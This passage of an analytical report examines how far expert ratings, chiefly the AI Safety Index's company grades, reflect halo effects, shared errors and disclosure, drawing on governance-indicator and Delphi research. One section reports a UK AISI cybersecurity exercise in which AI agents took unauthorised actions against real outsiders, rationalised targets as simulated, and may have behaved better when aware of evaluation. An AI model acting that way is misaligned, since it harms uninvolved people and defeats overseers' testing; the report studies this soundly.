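| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
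| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The scale runs from 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A− down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. The scorecard appears to round scores down when it converts them to letters. It lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, although the score is only 0.02 short of a C+ and the accompanying text calls it a C+. An F can therefore cover any score from 0 to just under 0.7, which hides differences between the weakest companies.

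### What silence does to a grade

Companies control most of the evidence, so the Institute can't independently verify what they say, and it can't assess some practices at all, such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft. When a company publishes nothing, reviewers have to decide how to interpret that. They disagreed in the governance domain, where some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

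Companies that didn't return the survey generally got lower grades. The five that did (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places overall, with an average score of 1.83. The other four average 0.58. Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01, so the perfect split is partly luck. xAI had answered in earlier editions but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering may have lowered its grade, but reviewers also criticised gaps in its testing and serious harms involving its products.

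Disclosure counts in several domains besides Information Sharing. Risk Assessment includes an indicator for how openly companies describe their methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and Governance includes one for whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy. Under Existential Safety, reviewers consider whether a company has published a credible strategy and relevant research. A company that did excellent work in all these areas but kept it private would get low grades in several domains.

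### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a subject influences the ratings of its separate traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after studying ratings that army officers gave their men. Ratings for qualities such as physique, intelligence and leadership were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be, suggesting that an officer who admired a soldier rated him highly on everything.

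Thorndike's reasoning depends on knowing roughly how closely the traits are really related. There is little reason to expect a strong link between a soldier's physique and his intelligence, but good reason to expect one between an AI company's risk assessments and its safety framework, since the same team may work on both. A high correlation between grades is therefore much weaker evidence of a halo than a high correlation between ratings of unrelated qualities.

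### Do governance ratings follow economic growth?

Governance researchers have argued at length about whether a halo effect biases country ratings. Kurtz and Schrank, the critics from the previous section, suspected that raters see a growing economy and conclude that its government must be competent. In a 2007 article, they concluded that growth was much more likely to improve governance than better governance was to increase growth.

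A test for the halo effect used each country's income per person, education, population and economic growth over the previous two years to predict the World Bank's rating of its government's effectiveness. Faster growth predicted better ratings even after controlling for the other three factors.

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who produced the World Bank's ratings, disputed this in a reply and a later rejoinder. *Growth and Governance* (2006) first reproduced the result and extended it to all six of their governance indicators over seven years. Growth had a statistically significant positive effect in 32 of the 42 regressions. They then used the logarithm of income, as is standard, and replaced the measure of education with one available for more countries, which raised the sample from about 100 countries to about 150. After these changes, growth had a significant positive effect in only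 six regressions and a significant negative effect in seven.

This shows that the original finding was fragile, but Kaufmann and colleagues changed the income measure, the education measure and the sample all at once, so readers can't tell which change removed the effect.

Their second argument is that growth could predict ratings without any halo. A country governed competently for 20 years should have grown faster in that time, and countries with fast long-run growth tend to have fast recent growth too. When they added 20-year growth to the original regressions, recent growth remained significant in only one of five years. Long-run growth also predicted how professional a country's civil service was, on a separate measure that they thought a halo was unlikely to affect.

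Finally, they calculated that even if the original result were entirely due to a halo effect, recent growth would account for only 1.6% to 5.6% of the variation in government effectiveness ratings. That would matter little when comparing Denmark with Somalia, but more in a study of how governance affects growth, which was the use that worried Kurtz and Schrank. Gutmann and colleagues later found that growth goes with lower perceived corruption at the same level of bribery, which is better evidence than either side had at the time.

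### How large would a halo have to be?

A related charge is that rich countries get good ratings simply because they are rich. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2005), in *Measuring Governance Using Cross-Country Perceptions Data*, worked out how strong this bias would have to be. They treated each rating as the true quality of governance plus an error, and let *s* be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from error. If the errors are unrelated to true governance, then:

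observed correlation with income = √(1 − s) × true correlation + √s × correlation of errors with income

The last correlation in the formula, between the errors and income, measures the halo. The observed correlation between ratings and income is about 0.8. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6. The typical margin of error in the ratings implies that *s* is about 0.06, so the first term is 0.58. The second term would have to be the remaining 0.22, and since √s is about 0.25, the errors would need a correlation of about 0.9 with income. If the true correlation were 0.4, even a perfect correlation between errors and income couldn't produce the observed 0.8.

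The conclusion depends on *s* being small, and Kaufmann and colleagues estimated *s* from how much their sources disagreed. This method can't detect a halo that all the sources share, because it causes no disagreement. They recognised the problem and tried doubling the margin of error, which raises *s* to 0.25 and lowers the necessary correlation to a little under 0.6. They still considered a halo of that size implausible. But if raters often use wealth as a shortcut when they know little about a country, a correlation of 0.6 between their errors and its income doesn't seem far-fetched.

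Kurtz and Schrank, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, argue that the reported margins of error are too small because many of the sources rely on one another. They simulated repeated measurements of each country's rule of law for 1996. Two measurements typically correlated at 0.91 with the reported margins, but at only 0.72 when the margins were doubled.

Stricter standards might also partly cancel a halo effect. One of the agencies behind the World Bank's ratings told Kaufmann and colleagues that it marks down rich countries that could afford to reduce corruption but don't. Similarly, an AI company known for its principles may attract more criticism when it seems to fall short of them. Several of the nine companies have reversed earlier bans on military use of their models or sought defence work, but according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed this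 only for Anthropic.

### What the scorecard's correlations show

Nobody outside the Institute can estimate *s* for the AI Safety Index, because it keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential. The published letters do allow a cruder version of Thorndike's check. In the order of the scorecard, the Risk Assessment grades convert to 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 1.3, 0, 0, 0.7, 0 and 0 points, and the Information Sharing grades to 3.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7. To get the correlation, subtract each column's average from its grades, multiply the results company by company, and add up the products, which gives 8.16. The squared differences from the average add up to 9.25 for Risk Assessment and 8.10 for Information Sharing. The correlation is 8.16 / √(9.25 × 8.10), or 0.94. The same calculation for every pair of domains gives these figures:

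| | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | 0.60 | | | | |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.95 | 0.70 | | | |
| Existential Safety | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | | |
| Governance | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.89 | |
| Information Sharing | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The ten correlations that don't involve Current Harms average 0.92, while the five that do average 0.72. Current Harms is the domain closest to outcomes, because four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks and another covers reported incidents. The highest correlation, 0.97, is between a company's openness and its preparations for controlling far more powerful AI, which are quite different things.

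These correlations are not robust, because much of their strength comes from the gap between three leading companies and the other six. Among those six, the correlation between Risk Assessment and Information Sharing falls from 0.94 to 0.79, and the one between Risk Assessment and Current Harms falls from 0.60 to −0.33. The difference between the two original correlations also depends almost entirely on Z.ai and Alibaba, which got an F for Risk Assessment but a C− for Current Harms. Across the remaining seven companies, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.88.

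### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose each domain grade is the sum of a component shared by all of a company's grades and a component specific to that domain. If the specific components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between any two domains is V / (V + 1), where V is the variance of the shared component divided by the variance of a specific one. A correlation of 0.92 requires V to be 11.5, so the grades in the five domains other than Current Harms vary mostly because of something that affects all of a company's grades.

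The formula gives the same result whatever that something is. It could be a halo effect, if reviewers gave an admired company a C+ and a less admired one a D+ for identical testing programmes, and did the same for governance and safety frameworks. It could be disclosure, if both companies test their models equally well but only one publishes the results. Or it could be a real difference in quality, since a company with a large safety team and managers who listen to it may write a better framework, run better tests and have more to publish.

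All three explanations predict the lower correlations for Current Harms, so those correlations don't distinguish between them. A benchmark score leaves less room for a reviewer's general impression to affect the grade. Disclosure also matters less, because outsiders can run benchmarks without the company's help. And if quality is the common factor, a company with good practices could still have many incidents, because a popular product has more chances to cause harm.

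The grades rule out a halo effect so strong that evidence hardly matters. Reviewers described Alibaba's benchmark results as "stronger than expected" and gave the company a better grade for Current Harms than Meta, which ranks above it overall. The comment suggests that they began with low expectations and changed their minds. They also gave Anthropic, one of the leaders, only a D+ for Existential Safety, and one reviewer said its retreat from earlier commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

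Harshness towards the whole industry is a different bias from a halo. The Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer, David Krueger, calling companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". If that view leads him to take half a point off every grade, the averages fall but the correlations don't change. Strict reviewing can explain why the best overall grade is a C+, but not why Anthropic scores eight times as much as Mistral.

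How the Institute assigns reviewers also limits one kind of halo effect. Thorndike's officers each rated every quality, so one officer's impression could affect the whole set of ratings. Not every reviewer of the index grades every domain, so one reviewer's impression can't spread across all six. Impressions that all seven reviewers share can still affect every domain, and since they work in the same field, they have probably read much of the same news about the nine companies.

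### When indicators reward a shared outlook

A company's reputation can also affect its grades through the choice of indicators. Kurtz and Schrank make this objection to the World Bank's rule-of-law rating. About two-thirds of the most heavily weighted sources came from investors or their advisers, and the rating covered courts and property rights but largely left out agencies that enforce labour or environmental law. A government that protected investors and neglected factory workers could therefore score well. Kaufmann and colleagues reply that businesspeople's opinions matter only if they change how countries rank, and that their critics never showed such a change.

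Some indicators in the AI Safety Index reward companies for sharing its organisers' concerns. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another records whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Both are defensible, because managers who dismiss a danger are unlikely to prepare for it. But a company can improve its grade through what its leaders say in interviews, even if its models behave no better than a rival's. Removing company names before grading wouldn't fix this, because the advantage comes from the indicators rather than from reviewers' opinions of the company.

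### Anchoring on last year's grade

Reputation can also make grades slow to reflect change. Reviewers who anchor on reputation start from what a company is known for, or from its last score, and adjust too little. If a company's practices deteriorate from 2.3 points to 1.0, and reviewers each time move only halfway from its last grade to the one the evidence supports, they will give it 1.65 in the first edition after the change, about 1.3 in the second and still more than 1.1 in the third. The index comes out twice a year, so the published grade would be too high for well over a year.

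Eight of the companies were also in the Winter 2025 edition, and their letter grades then have a correlation of 0.93 with their Summer 2026 scores. Reviewers may have anchored on the earlier grades, since only one member of the panel is new. But accurate reviewers would also give similar grades, because most companies probably changed little in half a year and 35 of the 37 indicators are the same. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so any anchoring was only partial.

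### Grades compared with behaviour

Evidence on how companies' models behave could help show whether the grades measure safety or reputation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, and finds no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions; its developer, Anthropic, has the highest overall grade.

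Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, or 3%, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

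The result doesn't show that Anthropic's grade was too high. The evidence cutoff for the index was 3 June, so the reviewers couldn't have known about the incident. They were also grading a company's practices, whereas AISI was testing one model that had open internet access and its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. AISI accepts that its test design contributed, because mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. In some runs, though, the agent misbehaved even when its instructions were correct.

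The incident does show that an overall grade is a poor guide to a particular model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models had similar problems, though Mythos 5's were particularly prominent. A ranking of companies based on this one exercise would therefore exaggerate the differences between them.

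Anthropic at first treated the incident largely as a problem with testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's August statement that the field needed a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic assessed what the behaviour revealed about the model itself. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If it is awareness, behavioural tests also have a validity problem, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test.

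The index's reviewers could also grade a company too highly without being swayed by its reputation, because they rely mostly on public documents. If a company's unpublished records showed weaker safety monitoring than its public reports suggest, disclosing those records would lower its grade.

### Who gets tested

Outside tests have much the same selection problem as voluntary disclosure. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that in September Anthropic for the first time released a model without giving it to AISI for testing. A company can't have an incident in AISI's tests if AISI doesn't test its models. Looking for problems can also make a company's record appear worse. Anthropic has described four other incidents in 2026, in which a misconfigured test gave its models internet access that they had been told they didn't have. It then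 searched its records, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Tests that outsiders can run without permission avoid part of this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of such tests on 1 December. It combines five evaluations of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering similar but harmless ones. The score includes both because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Reviewers' opinions of a company don't affect its score, and a company loses no points for disclosing little.

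However, the index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy. It also measures how models respond to requests, so it would probably miss behaviour like that in the AISI exercise, where nobody asked the agents to target outsiders. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their companies' own services but runs open models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. This realistically represents what a malicious user could do with each, but it means that a low score for an open model may reflect the decision to release it openly as much as its training.

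Anyone comparing these scores with the AI Safety Index would also have to choose one model to represent each company. If the scores and grades matched closely, that would suggest the grades at least partly reflect how models respond to harmful requests. A weak match would be harder to interpret, because a company could have excellent governance and a model that is easy to trick.

### How to tell the explanations apart

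The most direct test of a halo effect would be to have a second panel grade the companies from evidence sheets with the names removed. The correlations between domains should fall if the halo is strong, and stay about the same if reviewers are responding to disclosure or to real quality.

Hiding a company's identity would be difficult because the sheets describe well-known products and policies, many of which an expert would recognise. The organisers could ask reviewers to guess each company, then check whether the results differed where they guessed wrong. They could also invent a file of evidence, put an admired company's name on half the copies and a less admired company's name on the other half, and assign the copies to reviewers at random. Any systematic difference in grades would then be due to the name. Seven reviewers would be too few for this test. If grades for the same file have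 a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the name shifts the average by 0.3 points, a study in which each person grades one copy needs about 85 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

To test the effect of disclosure, some reviewers could see confidential evidence that others don't. Each explanation predicts a different set of results:

| Test | If there is a halo | If grades follow disclosure | If quality differs |
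|---|---|---|---|
| Remove company names | Correlations fall | Little change | Little change |
| Show reviewers confidential evidence | Grades move less than the evidence warrants | Secretive companies' grades change most | Companies keep roughly the same order |
| Compare grades with outsiders' tests of related behaviour | Weak match | Weak match | Stronger match |

Statistics on the published grades cannot replace these tests, because they cannot reliably separate the effects of disclosure, reputation and real quality. Adjusting for disclosure, as measured by the Information Sharing grades, reduces the correlation between Risk Assessment and Governance from 0.90 to 0.07, but disclosure may not explain the whole fall. If reviewers' general impressions also affect the Information Sharing grades, the adjustment removes the halo effect too. It would also remove much of any real difference in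 quality, because careful companies may disclose more. With only nine companies, changing one or two letter grades could also alter the result substantially.

Even a large effect in a study with names removed would not be enough to justify hiding company names in the index. Under the rational-rater model from the corruption research, someone with little direct evidence should rely partly on what they already know. A company's past conduct is also relevant to whether it will keep its promises. Removing the names could therefore make the grades fairer but less accurate. The Institute could instead publish both sets of grades, so readers could see how much each company's score depends on its name.

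## When raters agree, does that show they are right?

Seven experts grade companies for the AI Safety Index. If one reviewer is too harsh on a company and another too generous, averaging their grades cancels out part of both mistakes. This works only to the extent that reviewers make different mistakes. If all seven have read the same misleading report about a company, their grades may agree closely and all be wrong. This is an example of rater echo, which is agreement that arises because raters use the same sources or each other's ratings, so that their errors are correlated.

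### How much is another opinion worth?

Suppose that n raters estimate the same quantity. Each rater's error averages zero and has variance σ², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, which makes their covariance ρσ². The variance of the total error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair twice. Dividing the total by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

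variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the raters' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and averaging seven raters cuts the error variance to a seventh of a single rater's variance, σ². If ρ is 0.5, adding raters still reduces the variance, but never below half of σ².

This is easier to express as the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would be as accurate as the actual panel. The average of m independent ratings has a variance of σ²/m, and setting that equal to the formula above gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Seven reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75, independent raters.

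| Raters | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 35 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 120 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Averaging does not reduce a bias that every rater shares. If all raters tend to be too high by b, the average squared error is b² plus the variance above, and only the variance depends on the size of the panel. The experts who guessed the bribery rate in eight African cities gave, on average, four times the rate that residents reported. Recruiting another 350 experts in the same way would have made that average more precise without correcting the overestimate.

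A bias that shifts every country's or company's score equally doesn't change the ranking. But if raters share an error about one company, such as believing its testing is better than it is, that can change the company's rank as well as its score.

Researchers usually estimate error from how much raters disagree, which misses any error the raters share. In the Delphi study, 120 panellists gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous capabilities would lead to catastrophe, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, allowing for the shared error would widen the interval by a factor of √(1 + 120 × 0.1/0.9), or about 3.8, so that it ran from under 4% to almost 40%. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even a small one can matter more than the size of the panel.

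### How raters come to share errors

Raters can make the same mistake without seeing each other's scores. Knack (2006) points out in *Measuring Corruption in Eastern Europe and Central Asia* that people who rate countries may rely on the same publications. If a newspaper exaggerates a scandal, every analyst who reads it may mark the country down.

Some raters look at each other's scores. Knack, an economist at the World Bank, reports that the Bank's staff often adjusted their own country ratings to fit better with other organisations' rankings. He also cites a finding that the Economist Intelligence Unit's corruption ratings closely followed the World Economic Forum's earlier survey results, but not its results for the same year. He suggests the simplest explanation is that the analysts looked up the latest published survey before deciding on their ratings.

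Raters can also agree because of how they were selected. The World Economic Forum and the business school IMD both survey executives through local partner institutes, and they shared at least one partner in 12 of the 51 countries that both covered. Many of the same executives probably answered both surveys. Transparency International based Iceland's 2002 corruption score on six sources, but three were successive World Economic Forum surveys and the other three were successive IMD surveys. In a country that small, the two organisations would have struggled to find separate groups of internationally experienced executives. The Delphi study also recruited partly by asking participants to nominate colleagues, who may well have similar training and read the same research.

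Old scores are another common source. When a survey comes out only every few years, the World Bank's governance indicators reuse its latest results until new ones appear. When Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) left out the reused results in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, the scores barely changed, but their standard errors rose by an average of 3% to 8%, depending on the indicator. They see this as evidence that reusing old results improves precision. That is reasonable if governance changes slowly, but part of the apparent precision comes from counting an old answer as if it were new.

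### The dispute over the governance indicators

The Worldwide Governance Indicators, which include the Control of Corruption rating, draw on 35 sources, though no country appears in all of them. Each country's score has a margin of error, calculated on the assumption that the sources' errors are independent. On a scale where one unit is the standard deviation across countries, the standard error of a country's score is 1 / √(1 + the sum of 1/σ² for each source), where σ² is the variance of that source's error.

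With ten sources whose errors are independent and each have a variance of 0.5, the standard error is 1/√21, or 0.22, and the 90% margin of error is 0.36. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the ten sources would count as only 2.7 independent ones, and the margin would be 0.65. Under the indicators' rule of thumb, two countries differ significantly if their intervals don't overlap, so the gap needed would rise from about 0.7 to 1.3.

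Knack argues that many published differences between countries would no longer be significant if analysts could correct for sources borrowing from one another. His most striking evidence concerns the International Country Risk Guide, which a private company sells to investors. Its monthly corruption ratings rarely changed much, and between September and October 2001 only Switzerland's did. In November the company cut more than 40 ratings and raised 10. The correlation between its ratings and the Corruption Perceptions Index published that June rose from 0.72 before the change to 0.91 after it.

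The company didn't answer Knack's repeated requests for an explanation. A jump that large in one month, after 17 years without anything similar, looks like an adjustment to match Transparency International's famous index. It is much less likely, though possible, that the company's analysts moved closer to the index by independently reviewing their own evidence. The World Bank's indicators then included both the adjusted ratings and many of the sources behind that index.

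Borrowing also distorts the weights. The indicators give more weight to sources that agree with the others, on the assumption that agreement is a sign of accuracy. If several expert ratings share errors, they will agree and gain weight, and a source with independent information will look inaccurate. In 2002 and 2004, Control of Corruption gave Freedom House's expert ratings, *Nations in Transit*, 24 times the weight of a survey that asked firms in mostly the same countries about bribes. Some difference in weight may be fair because the survey covers only corruption that affects businesses, but it is still odd for a measure of corruption to give so little weight to people who have been asked for bribes.

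The indicators' producers have rejected this criticism several times. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007), in *The worldwide governance indicators project*, answered eleven critiques, two of which concerned the independence of the sources. According to GSDRC's summary of their paper, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, they argued that sources using similar data are unlikely to make exactly the same errors, and that sources may agree because they are accurate. Agreement may indeed reflect accuracy, which is why the dispute is hard to settle. The argument about errors doesn't help much, because a correlation between errors far below 1 is enough to make the published margins of error too narrow.

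Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, tried to test for shared errors. They reasoned that commercial rating agencies might copy each other but were less likely to share errors with surveys of business executives. If the agencies copied each other, their ratings should agree more closely with one another than with the surveys. They compared four agencies with two surveys for every year since 2005. On five of the six indicators, the agencies agreed with the surveys about as closely as with each other. The agencies' ratings also did not grow more alike over time, as they might have if the agencies kept adjusting towards each other.

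This is evidence against heavy copying, though Kaufmann and Kraay call it "suggestive, not conclusive". One weakness is that they used the World Economic Forum and IMD surveys, which Knack had already singled out as less independent than other firm surveys because their internationally experienced respondents are more likely to know the published rankings. The comparison also starts four years after the most suspicious episode, so it would miss any convergence that was complete by then.

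The test also works only if the agencies and the surveys are about equally accurate. Suppose each agency's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the true quality of governance, and each survey's ratings have a correlation of 0.95. Without shared errors, an agency's ratings would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 with a survey's, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with another agency's. If researchers found a correlation of 0.76 in both cases, they would see no sign of an echo. Yet the agencies' errors would have a correlation of (0.76 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.33, and the four agencies would count as only two independent ones. If the surveys were less accurate than the agencies, the test would suggest an echo where there was none.

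Jiang and colleagues, who now produce the indicators, accept that experts' judgements may overlap. They exclude any source that explicitly draws on existing ratings, but this rule can't detect whether an analyst checked a rival's score before choosing their own. They also report that the scores hardly change when they leave out any single source or weight all sources equally. These checks show that no single source dominates, but neither would reveal an error shared by most of the sources. Expert assessments make up 21 of the 35 sources, so they would still supply most of the information under equal weights. Knack had instead proposed giving equal weight to each type of source, such as firm surveys, household surveys and expert ratings.

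Knack showed that some borrowing among raters probably happens, but not how much. Nobody can measure the raters' shared errors directly without knowing the true quality of governance, so the published margins of error are best treated as minimums.

### Company grades from a single evidence file

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index all work from the same grading sheets, so they can make the same errors without copying each other. If the staff who compile the sheets overlook a company's testing programme, every reviewer who relies on the sheets will overlook it too. Sharing the sheets does make the grades more consistent, because differences between grades don't depend on which reviewer happened to read which article.

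Adding reviewers would do little about this. If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four reviewers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and seven to only 1.75. The Future of Life Institute would probably learn more by having a second team compile its own evidence on a few companies and giving that evidence to half of the panel. Any difference between the two halves' grades, beyond what chance would produce, would show how much the grades depend on who gathered the evidence.

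Different indexes also share material. For the Safety Frameworks domain, the Institute took its indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ranking of companies' safety frameworks, and used evidence that SaferAI had collected. For research on existential safety, it used a tracker from AILabWatch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman. Reusing good work is sensible, and the Institute's own reviewers did all the scoring. But if SaferAI and the Institute both rank a company's framework highly, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

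### What happens between Delphi rounds

The Delphi method deliberately lets experts influence each other. Panellists in the MIT study saw the histograms, the anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments that the researchers wrote with help from language models. A slanted summary could have influenced everyone who read it, although the panellists could check it against the comments.

Saeri and colleagues argue that feedback lets experts learn from each other's reasoning and corrects disagreements caused only by misunderstood definitions. Anonymity should also reduce the pressure to defer to famous colleagues. These are good reasons to use the method, especially in a study whose definitions confused some participants. If one panellist knows about a cyberattack that the others have missed, the ratings would be more independent if that panellist didn't share it, but the estimate would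 be worse.

Raters' answers can converge without the group's average becoming more accurate. Suppose every rater moves halfway towards that average. The average doesn't change, but the spread of answers halves. A confidence interval calculated from that spread also becomes half as wide, which makes the average look twice as precise.

Feedback improves the average only if the people who are most wrong move furthest. Say the true answer is 10 and three people guess 8, 12 and 40, for an average of 20. If the person who guessed 40 comes down to 20 and the others don't move, the average improves to 13.3. If that person stays at 40 and the other two go up to 20, the average worsens to 26.7.

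Experiments show that seeing other people's answers can make a group agree more without making it more accurate, but can also improve its accuracy. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students answer factual questions five times. Only some saw other people's answers between attempts. Seeing them made the answers more alike and the students more confident, but didn't make the group reliably more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested 1,360 people. When everyone had equal influence, group averages became more accurate, because people with better first guesses tended to revise them less. When everybody could see one person's answer, the group moved towards that answer, whether it was right or wrong.

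The record of Delphi studies is fairly encouraging. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi panels with simple averages of estimates from people who hadn't interacted. The panels were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and equally accurate in two. However, many such experiments used students and questions with known answers. When the question is the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, nobody can tell which first guesses were good, so it is harder to say who should revise their estimate towards whose.

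The obvious check on the MIT study is how far its estimates moved between rounds, but the main text doesn't report this. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could calculate it if the files keep each round separate. They would need to compare only people who answered every round, because dropouts could shift the average even if nobody changed their mind. Small movements would also be hard to interpret because the forms were pre-filled, so an unchanged answer might reflect conviction or just reluctance to go through the form again.

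Panellists still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe after feedback, so feedback didn't produce complete conformity. They agreed more about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them. On these questions, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly. The researchers describe items that met this threshold as genuine agreement. The threshold is strict enough to show that panellists agreed, but it doesn't show whether they would have agreed without seeing each other's answers. The first-round answers would be better evidence of that.

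### Signs of an echo

The best evidence that raters judged independently is a record of what each one thought before seeing anyone else's view. If most of a panel's agreement was already there in the first round, seeing each other's answers can't have caused it, although having read the same sources still could have. Later convergence is more convincing when raters cite a fact they hadn't known than when they simply move towards the middle of the panel's answers.

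Timing can also reveal borrowing. Independent raters who respond to real events should tend to change their scores at about the same time. A rater who repeatedly matches another's previous score, or who revises dozens of scores at once when nothing has happened in the countries concerned, is probably following someone else.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from methods that would go wrong in different ways. Knack suggests that a firm survey, a household survey and one expert assessment may be more informative than nine expert assessments. A household survey can miss corruption among ministers and an expert can misjudge petty bribery, but there is little reason to expect both to be wrong about the same country in the same way. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the estimates are close. Saeri and colleagues note that their results broadly agree with those from forecasting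 platforms to within an order of magnitude. A panel estimate of 20% and a platform forecast of 2% would meet that standard, so this agreement is weak support for any particular figure.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers that people's judgements are not independent. Two students may both get a question right because they know the subject, but if they give the same unusual wrong answer, a teacher will suspect copying or a bad textbook. Survey organisers could likewise include questions whose answers they can check, then calculate how closely the panellists' errors are correlated. In the African study, nearly all the experts guessed too high, which is a clear sign of a shared error. If the errors of 120 AI experts had a correlation of 0.3 on such questions, their average answer would deserve about as much weight as the average of three independent opinions. It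 might deserve less for catastrophes, because experts have no direct experience of them and may depend even more on the same few arguments.

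## Do expert rankings of AI risks match the incident record?

Experts who agree with one another may share the same mistakes, so their rankings need to be checked against evidence from outside the panel. In the most direct check so far, an expert ranking of security risks agreed only weakly with public incidents. Comparisons covering a wider range of AI risks also show large gaps. Many of these gaps arise because expert surveys and incident databases measure different things, so they are weak evidence that the experts are wrong.

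### The OWASP Top 10

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, keeps a list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on large language models. Companies use it to decide which risks to defend against, test for and audit. For the 2026 edition, about 29 security practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the working group folded into one of the original ten.

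Lambros and Wilson, who lead the project, compared the vote with 6,639 labelled incidents. Nearly all (6,297) came from three databases of software vulnerabilities, which mostly describe flaws in particular programs and how to fix them. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, the repository of AI incidents and controversies, and read more like news summaries. Three language models marked more than a third of the incidents as out of scope and sorted the rest into the 20 categories.

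Correcting the counts for misclassified incidents takes two rates. Precision is the share of a category's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of its true incidents that the models found. The basic correction is:

true incidents = labelled incidents × precision / recall

If the models put 100 incidents in a category with a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%, then 50 of the labels are correct, and those 50 are a quarter of the true total of 200. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model that makes this kind of correction and carries the uncertainty about precision and recall through to the final ranking. To estimate precision and recall, they checked 323 labels by hand and had one reviewer work through 1,200 incidents.

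The correction is least reliable for the AIAAIC incidents. None of the 323 checks covered them, so the model starts from an assumed average precision of 50%. It also uses an assumed recall of about 1% for 16 of the 20 categories. At those values, each labelled incident counts as about 50 true ones (0.5 / 0.01), so a few news stories could move a category far up the ranking.

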